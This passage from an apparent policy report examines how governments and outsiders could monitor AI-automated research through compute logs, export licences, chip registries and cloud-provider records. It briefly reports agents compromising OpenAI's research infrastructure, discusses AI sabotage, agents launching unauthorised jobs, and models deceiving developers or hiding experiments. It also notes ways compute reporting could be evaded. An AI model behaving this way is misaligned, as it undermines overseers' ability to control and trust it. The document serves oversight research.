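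The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need these to judge the 80 per cent figure. An estimate of algorithmic progress, for instance, would indicate how much of the extra speed came from better methods.

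On 4 December, Anthropic also refused to give the unredacted report or the omitted information to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose chair had asked about the redactions. In the reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The commercial reason is believable, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace would be very valuable to its competitors. It is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a parliamentary committee, which can take evidence in confidence.

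METR relies on the companies it assesses to give it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. One team member had also received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

Companies that sell coding agents have a commercial reason to report that their own engineers use them for nearly everything. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to volunteer strong results on research benchmarks, which help with marketing and recruitment, and to omit weak ones. They also see a reason for companies to withhold evidence that AI systems do better research without people, because it could provoke public concern about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. High figures may also bring a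 company closer to the thresholds in its own safety framework, beyond which it has promised costly safeguards.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

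In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They disagreed narrowly over Anthropic's early warning threshold, at which the company's own policy calls for more caution. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

Staff surveys have been a weaker basis for such judgements. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, and conducted 53 interviews, about how AI had changed their work. The company's earlier risk report, published in February 2026, still used a survey as part of its case. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated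 answers to such questions. Anthropic also had better evidence that it did not make public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a non-public supplement that included results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

So twice in one year, access to private records revealed a less reassuring picture than the public account had given. Two cases at a single company don't establish a general bias towards understatement. Anthropic also chose to give METR access and let it publish its criticism, and a company that allowed no such access would face no such findings.

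### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is the usual starting point for working out how a developer divides its compute between uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent a little under $500 million of its research compute on final training runs and about $4.5 billion on experiments, data generation and models that were never released. OpenAI spent about $2 billion more on compute to serve customers. Neither this breakdown nor Epoch AI's rougher one for 2025 lists research agents separately, and they used little compute in 2024.

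OpenAI's researchers now use agents much more than they did. The company values this use at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In October the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Measured in eight-hour days, the agents' running time passed human working time in June and was 3.1 times as much by mid-August.

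These figures give a rough idea of the total. Suppose that a research organisation has 1,000 people, and that each uses $2,400 of inference on 250 working days a year:

1,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $600 million.

The headcount is invented, and list prices are probably well above what the computation costs OpenAI. On the other hand, a tenth of researchers used more than ten times the median in August, so the mean must be far above the median. The result is comparable to what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024, and it leaves out the experiments the agents launch, which run on other machines and may cost much more than the agents' own reasoning.

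Dollar figures are a poor substitute for chip-hours here. If researchers switch to a newer model with a higher price per word, their reported spending rises even if they use the same number of chips. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by publishing the share of its chips that serve internal agents.

OpenAI published something close to a controlled experiment on GPU allocation. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it further restricted Astra, its most capable class of model, because of possible critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 per cent, while those for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss.

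Those percentages are consistent only if the other models were using nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra before the restriction. Total GPU use in these workloads then fell by only about 2 per cent. An outsider measuring the site's power consumption would very likely have missed a restriction that cut work on the most advanced model by more than half. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A government that limited self-improvement would therefore need to know which model each job was training, as well as how many chips were busy. OpenAI evidently has that information in its scheduling records.

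Anthropic publishes three measures, which cover compute allocation, AI-led research and oversight of agents. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The reported split therefore still comes only from Anthropic. The company says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

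### Indicators that a compute log could supply

Chan and colleagues set out fourteen indicators of AI R&D automation and its effects. Eight of them need tests, surveys or records of people's work, so compute data would add almost nothing. Those eight include AI systems' scores on research tasks, comparisons of human and AI teams, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches. The table covers the other six. The first column follows the paper, and the other two are this report's assessment of what could be learned from a log that lists each job, its chip-hours and the account that submitted it.

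| Indicator | What a compute log could supply | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Operations used in each run | Test scores for the resulting models |
| Incidents in which AI subverts research | Jobs that nobody authorised | Sabotage inside an authorised job |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Compute budget per person | Headcount and quality of work |
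| Distribution of compute among research activities | Nearly all of it, if jobs carry accurate labels | A check on the labels |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chip-hours, which prices turn into dollars | Payroll and other costs |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Whether agents launch jobs they shouldn't | The permissions themselves |

The distribution of compute is the most useful of these for monitoring. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference as the number of research agents grows. They note that companies still need to develop systems for classifying their compute use. Those systems would have to count reinforcement learning separately, since it generates a great deal of internal inference even when people design every run. A developer that reported only that 40 per cent of its compute went to internal inference could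 be running thousands of research agents or a few long training jobs.

Compute's share of spending is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. If a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $8 billion on compute, compute's share is 80 per cent. Doubling the compute spending to train a larger model would raise the share to 89 per cent, even if the same people still made the same decisions. A rising share is therefore informative only alongside other measures, and the paper recommends using all fourteen measures this way.

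A more direct indicator would be the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. It reflects the purpose of the compute as well as the amount, but a single large run could dominate it. Suppose engineers design one training run that uses 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, while agents design 9,000 experiments of 100 chip-hours each, or 900,000 chip-hours in total. The agents designed nearly every experiment, yet the ratio is only one to eight. Leaving out final training runs and reporting the number of experiments alongside the chip-hours would represent the agents' role more fairly.

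The ratio also depends on what "designed" means. An engineer might write a one-line goal and leave everything else to an agent, or specify every setting and have the agent just type them in. The developer could use Epoch AI's levels to distinguish these cases by recording a level for each job when it is submitted. The log alone won't show the level. If agents submit jobs through their users' accounts, every experiment will appear under a human name, so the developer would first have to give agents their own accounts.

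Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the indicators: the distribution of compute, compute's share of spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and subversion incidents. Governments might publish only industry-wide totals, which would protect commercial secrets but could hide one company automating much faster than the others. Outside researchers can estimate the distribution of compute from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, but only in broad categories.

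In an August report for the Institute for Progress, a US policy research organisation, Fist and colleagues propose that policymakers first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. The company would have to be able to show that it had moved the compute, so the proposal relies on allocation records. An indicator that only rose over time would not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues object that the existing metrics have no such thresholds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a value at which its own figures would lead it to limit automated research.

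### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring information about AI research inside companies. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

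However, the law defines catastrophic risk by harm, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through, for example, weapons assistance, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. A company would not have to report anything merely because its research had doubled in speed. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A research agent that openly designed a much better successor would not meet this definition, though it might if it hid its experiments.

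New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires companies to disclose what share of their research AI leads or how much compute their agents use.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must document the compute used for training. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess that risk and report serious incidents. But the duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. Under the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's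 rights. A developer could argue that a model used only for research falls outside the rules until it, or a successor, goes on sale. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, since the research might count as essential to the resulting product.

Federal law in the United States has no equivalent. The AI Incident Reporting Act described earlier is still a proposal, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Fist and colleagues recommend legislation on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

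### Asking people what the compute was for

People who work at a developer can explain why a job ran, which logs of chip-hours don't record. One way to ask them is through the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, in which staff explain their research without AI help. The format resembles a thesis defence or a design review. Each audit covers a "contribution", a piece of work defined by its purpose, such as a change to the training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and the people who directed it answer for it as a group.

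The standard requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. Nobody has to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because the field in general cannot. A single failure halts only the contribution in question, but after repeated failures the unit would lose its authority to release models and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal.

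A modest number of audits would be enough to find a widespread problem. If nobody understood one contribution in ten, 22 audits chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one such case:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

At one in a hundred, the same confidence would take about 230. Auditors with a compute log could do better by giving extra weight to jobs that used the most chips or that agents submitted.

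The audits test understanding rather than authorship, so an engineer who learned everything about an experiment that an agent proposed, designed and ran would pass. To learn about recursive self-improvement, the auditor would also have to ask who suggested the experiment, what the alternatives were and which model would use the result. The auditor could then compare the answers with agents' transcripts. No AI developer is known to have made such audits a condition for continuing its work.

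Whistleblowers could provide evidence that a company had left out of its answers, such as that a cluster labelled "evaluation" was training a model. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report to the authorities a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule jobs and run clusters would be among the first to notice a false label, but they may not be protected. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it helps only if the reported conduct is a breach.

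Compute records would help investigators check a tip from an employee, which is hard to act on alone. An informant might say that agents had designed and trained a new model on a particular cluster during a specific two-week period. If investigators found a matching run in the logs, they could ask for its files. The records could show that the company's account of those two weeks was wrong, though they cannot prove the allegation.

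Audits and whistleblowing both rely on somebody knowing what the agents are doing, which may become less common. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world." They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent and has described the steps by which companies adopt AI. He placed Anthropic on the third step, where people manage by exception, and said it was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. At that point, an auditor might find that the only explanation for an experiment was in the transcript of the agent that launched it.

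## Chip sales records, reporting rules and export controls

Governments can learn about an AI developer's compute without relying on the developer to volunteer the information. Chip makers keep sales records, exporters apply for licences, and some laws have required companies to report large training runs or clusters. Most of this paperwork exists to keep advanced chips out of China, so it covers American developers poorly, although they report the most automated research. A US company that buys chips for a US data centre needs no export licence, and since January 2025 no federal rule has required it to report the resulting cluster.

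### US reporting duties since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations had to report its plans, its protections against theft of the weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23.

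The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The rule covered clusters in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a number format, so it was unclear whether a cluster of 60,000 H100s had to be reported.

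In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported work under way or planned for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office, and the department never finalised the rule.

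The follow-up questions could have been the most useful part for detecting self-improvement, because officials could have asked how much of a planned training run had been designed by AI agents. The cluster reports would have covered only capacity.

An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Access tied to release may come too late to catch automated research, because a company could use a model internally for a year, including to help design its successor, before the 30-day window opened. State laws on internal use fill only part of this gap.

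### The European notification rule

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, but it still has to notify the Commission.

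The Act also counts more computation than the final training run. Its preamble includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If one model is used to generate training data for its successor, that inference should therefore count towards the successor's total. The preamble does not mention small experiments, which are a harder case because a thousand short runs may teach a developer how to train a model without contributing directly to its weights. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that such experiments, together with data generation and unreleased models, cost developers several times as much as their final runs.

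| Rule | Trigger | What the government learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, models | 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures, test results | Revoked |
| US order of 2023, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Location and total computing power | Revoked |
| BIS proposal of 2024 | The same two figures | Quarterly updates, with answers to follow-up questions | Never finalised |
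| US order of June 2026 | The developer volunteers | How a model performs shortly before release | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | That a model has crossed the threshold, with supporting information | In force |

The AI Act has no equivalent of the American cluster report. EU energy law comes closest, since operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use every year. An official could estimate the size of a site from its reported energy use, but not the number of accelerators in it.

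### How an export licence works

Suppose that a cloud company in Malaysia orders 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first has to classify the chips. US export rules use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 the score is

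989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the 4,800 at which the most tightly controlled category begins.

The manufacturer then checks whether chips in that category need a licence for this destination, buyer and use. Chips going to Malaysia now need one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report those transactions.

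Next, the manufacturer applies to BIS online. The application lists the purchaser, any intermediaries, the final user, the destination, quantity, price and intended use. BIS shares it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the agencies agree, BIS issues a licence for a fixed quantity, often with conditions such as a ban on resale. When the servers ship, the exporter files a declaration that includes the licence number, so officials can compare the shipment with the approval. BIS can also send an officer to count the servers at their destination.

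Officials would know from this paperwork that a named company had 8,000 accelerators in Malaysia, with a combined peak of about 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would know much less about what the accelerators were for. The intended use on the form might be "commercial cloud services", which would be accurate whether the customers ran a shopping website or a thousand research agents. The form is also completed before the chips arrive, and the customers may change every week.

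### Following a chip after the sale

A chip registry would extend this record beyond the first delivery by listing each accelerator's serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to update the entry whenever they sold or moved a chip. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every entry. With a sample of 300 serial numbers, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a company that had diverted 1 per cent of a large stock, by the same arithmetic as for comprehension audits.

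On-site audits work only if the company can't prepare for them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. With enough warning, a company could move equipment before the auditors came.

Location verification could check the registry between inspections. A reference server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware.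 Otherwise, an accomplice's computer in Singapore could answer for it.

Real networks are slower than this, because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

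Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does some of this. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and assesses their locations from signal delays and automatic server measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia has not given a start date. The tool covers far fewer chips than OpenAI alone uses, and a company that bought smuggled chips would have good reason not to install it.

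### Three bills in the defence package

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips shipped abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal sent when the chip comes online, an inspection of the facility or the company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation would be weaker evidence than a signed location signal, which would be hard to fake.

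The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres as well. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the machines used to make chips.

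None of the three is law yet. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that all of them were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from last year's bill, but Nvidia's chief executive has since faced hostile questions in the Senate about smuggling.

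Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to go further with a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The licence would apply throughout the chip's working life, and its conditions could in principle cover what the chip is used for, but a government would still need a way to check that the owner was complying with them.

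### Kimi K3 and the limits of controlling shipments

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export controls to build it. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). His statement is more cautious than the headline because it doesn't specify how much of K3's training, if any, took place in Thailand.

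In *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Ferreira (2026) describes the US government's claim that the company both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The purchase would need a licence, but Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law did not then restrict cloud providers from selling compute to Chinese companies. In the same article, from early November, she reported that the company was also looking for chips in Europe.

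If Moonshot did rent GB300s in Thailand, the export paperwork could still have been accurate. It would have recorded a delivery to a data centre in Thailand, and the chips would have stayed there. Moonshot's engineers could have sent their code and data from China over the internet and downloaded the finished weights.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on Fable's answers. This would have involved a third location, the servers that Anthropic used to produce those answers. In chip records, that computation would look like ordinary service to customers. Even a complete list of the accelerators that Moonshot owned or rented would therefore leave out some of the compute behind K3.

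In mid-November, BIS moved to close the rental gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, an operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them, which makes know-your-customer checks part of export control.

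This is the closest that US export law has come to regulating how companies use chips abroad, but the licence requirement still depends on the customer's nationality. It could apply to a Chinese company that rented a large cluster to forecast the weather, but would not apply to an American company that used the same cluster to let AI agents design their successor.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

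Any count of China's AI chips based on official records will be too low because it will miss smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that hundreds of thousands have got through in total, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). These estimates are too wide to give a precise figure for China's compute, but they suggest that smugglers have brought in enough chips to equip at least one very large cluster, if a buyer could gather them in one place.

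One reported deal shows how difficult it is to trace chips. Stan describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, about 350 per cent above the going US rate. The servers belonged to a company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where that business got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. Nvidia says the companies involved are not its customers.

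The evidence came from a bank loan that the owner had secured with the servers and the rental contract. Export records would have been little help, because Bloomberg could not confirm that anyone had obtained a licence for these servers. Investigators looking for undeclared compute may therefore learn more from loan agreements, insurance policies and unusually high rental prices than from customs data.

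At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covers 256 accelerators. They would take years to perform 10^26 operations, so a government worried only about very large training runs could reasonably ignore them. But they could run eight campaigns like Athanor, which used 32 GPUs, at once.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Large sites are much harder to hide than 32 servers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000. That is roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use. Such a cluster needs a substation, rows of backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment, most of which is visible in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI already tracks large data centres by combining these images with building permits, and it estimates a site's power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units.

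Heat provides a separate check because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect warm roofs and plumes from cooling towers, and an analyst could look for a site that stays equally warm day and night. However, freely available thermal images are coarse. Each Landsat thermal pixel is about 100 metres across, so a data centre inside a steelworks would be very hard to pick out. An operator could also release the heat into a river. Even a clear signal doesn't identify the equipment, since Bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centres also give off steady heat.

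In supply-chain accounting, investigators add up the advanced chips that manufacturers have produced, subtract those that are at declared sites, have failed or are still in warehouses, and check whether any are unaccounted for. Because few companies make the chips or the specialised memory inside them, investigators can check one manufacturer's figures against its suppliers'. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method to track uranium and plutonium.

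The main difficulty with chip accounting is error in the counts. Suppose factories have made 5 million accelerators and inspectors can account for 4.9 million. If the production figure is uncertain by 3 per cent, or 150,000 chips, the missing 100,000 could be a secret cluster or a mistake in the books. Accounting is more useful in combination with the other methods. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 125 megawatts, and satellite analysts could look for it. But if the owner split the chips among 200 buildings, each site would need only about 600 kilowatts, and analysts would have little chance of finding them from above.

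Chinese-made accelerators are also hard to account for, because foreign investigators have no access to the factories' books. Google's own chips are easier to account for because outside factories make them, although many go straight into Google's data centres and never appear in customer sales records.

### What 100,000 chips could be doing

Suppose that all the records are complete and accurate. A government knows that one developer has 100,000 accelerators in a single data centre, and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Using all of them, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days, and a run at the EU threshold takes about three.

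The developer could instead divide the cluster into groups of 64 chips and run about 1,560 experiments at once. If each lasted a day, the cluster would complete about 45,000 experiments in the same 29 days. The total would still be 10^26 operations, but each experiment would use only 2.2 × 10^21, or 1/45,000 of the American threshold. Either AI agents or engineers could propose every experiment. The developer could also use all 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions. The invoice, the registry entry and the location signal would be the same in every case.

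The records do establish an upper limit on a company's computing capacity. The Malaysian company with 8,000 chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations at the same rate, so a government could be fairly confident that the company had not done so in a month, provided that it had no undeclared or rented chips. The limit is more useful for ruling out large training runs than automated research, because research experiments can be so small.

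The records contain almost nothing about what the chips will be used for, because buyers acquire hardware before deciding on most of the jobs it will run. An accelerator lasts for years and can switch jobs in minutes, which is how OpenAI could shift GPUs from Astra to other models within a week in August. Purchases of specialised hardware are a partial exception, since a developer that ordered many inference-only chips would probably not be planning to train on them. But research agents also run on inference, so the developer could be planning either to serve more customers or to automate more research.

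Officials can use a reporting form to ask developers directly about purpose, as BIS might have done with its proposed follow-up questions. They would then have to check the developers' own statements against evidence from inside the data centre.

### Cost, privacy and trade

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that they could implement the measures. Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when journalists asked. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence overseas is better evidence that tracking is feasible, since the company would be unlikely to impose software on its own customers if it thought the idea unworkable.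 However, location signals that withstand a determined smuggler are harder to build than software for customers who cooperate.

Privacy is a more serious concern. A registry would contain the location of nearly every important data centre, which would make it a valuable target for spies. Buyers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could report other things, or could let a foreign government switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A well-designed location check sends only the chip's identity and a signed reply, and a trusted intermediary could pass only the country on to the government. General monitoring software may collect more, including data on how customers use their machines.

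Licensing also reduces sales and causes delays. Faisal reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. The new licence requirements in South-East Asia affect legitimate businesses as well as smugglers, and some buyers may turn to Chinese chips, whose sales Washington can't track. A government that values sales records should take that loss of information into account. Supporters of the controls would answer that slowing China's AI development is worth the lost sales. That is a reason to refuse chips to certain buyers, which monitoring doesn't require. A reporting duty for large domestic clusters, like the one in the 2023 order, would not restrict exports and would cover the American developers whose research is already the most automated.

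## What cloud providers and data-centre operators can see

A data-centre operator knows more about its chips than the company that sold them, because it keeps records when it assigns servers to customers, bills for the hours and watches for faults. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use these records to check what AI developers report, much as they use banks' records to look for money laundering. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns part of this idea into two algorithms. Both papers are design studies based on what providers already measure. Neither tested its method on records from a data centre where a leading developer trains its models.

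### Records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's information into five levels, based on published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. The table's last column extends their scheme to automated research.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it could add about automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, bank details, login addresses | Yes | Which company pays for the experiments |
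| Billing | Type and number of accelerators, hours used | Yes | How many short jobs the company runs, and their size |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Clues to whether a job is training or inference |
| Server and chip | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | The same clues in finer detail |
| Code and data | Training scripts, settings, datasets | No | What each experiment was testing |

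Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, because the provider assigns the machines and records how long the customer has them. A customer can give a false name or log in through another country. It can also alter a job to change the power and traffic readings, though this would probably slow the job.

Code and data would reveal the most about a job, but providers normally look at them only with the customer's consent, for maintenance or when the law requires it. An investigator with a court order might obtain a training script that routine monitoring would not reveal. Heim and colleagues think that special hardware could eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the rest of it.

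A provider can calculate the most computation that a job could have performed from the bill alone. Suppose a customer rents 64 accelerators for a day, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second:

64 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10^21 operations.

The true figure will be lower. Counters inside the accelerators would give a closer estimate. Power draw would too, but less precisely, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimation "compute accounting". It is useful even if the provider does not know what the customer is running, because no single job can use more compute than the customer's total.

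Identifying the type of job takes more work. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The provider would then run known jobs on those configurations and use the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers renting such hardware would declare their intended use, software would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at a steady rate, with regular traffic between servers and little to the internet. They also warned that a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

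The scheme divides AI work into four stages: design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. In the design stage, researchers try out model designs, algorithms and datasets, which is also most of what a research agent does. The paper recommends filtering jobs by size and ignoring the vast majority of them. This is a sensible way to find giant training runs because it requires few staff and little intrusion, but it would also discard most of the evidence of automated research before anyone looked at it.

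### Know-your-customer checks

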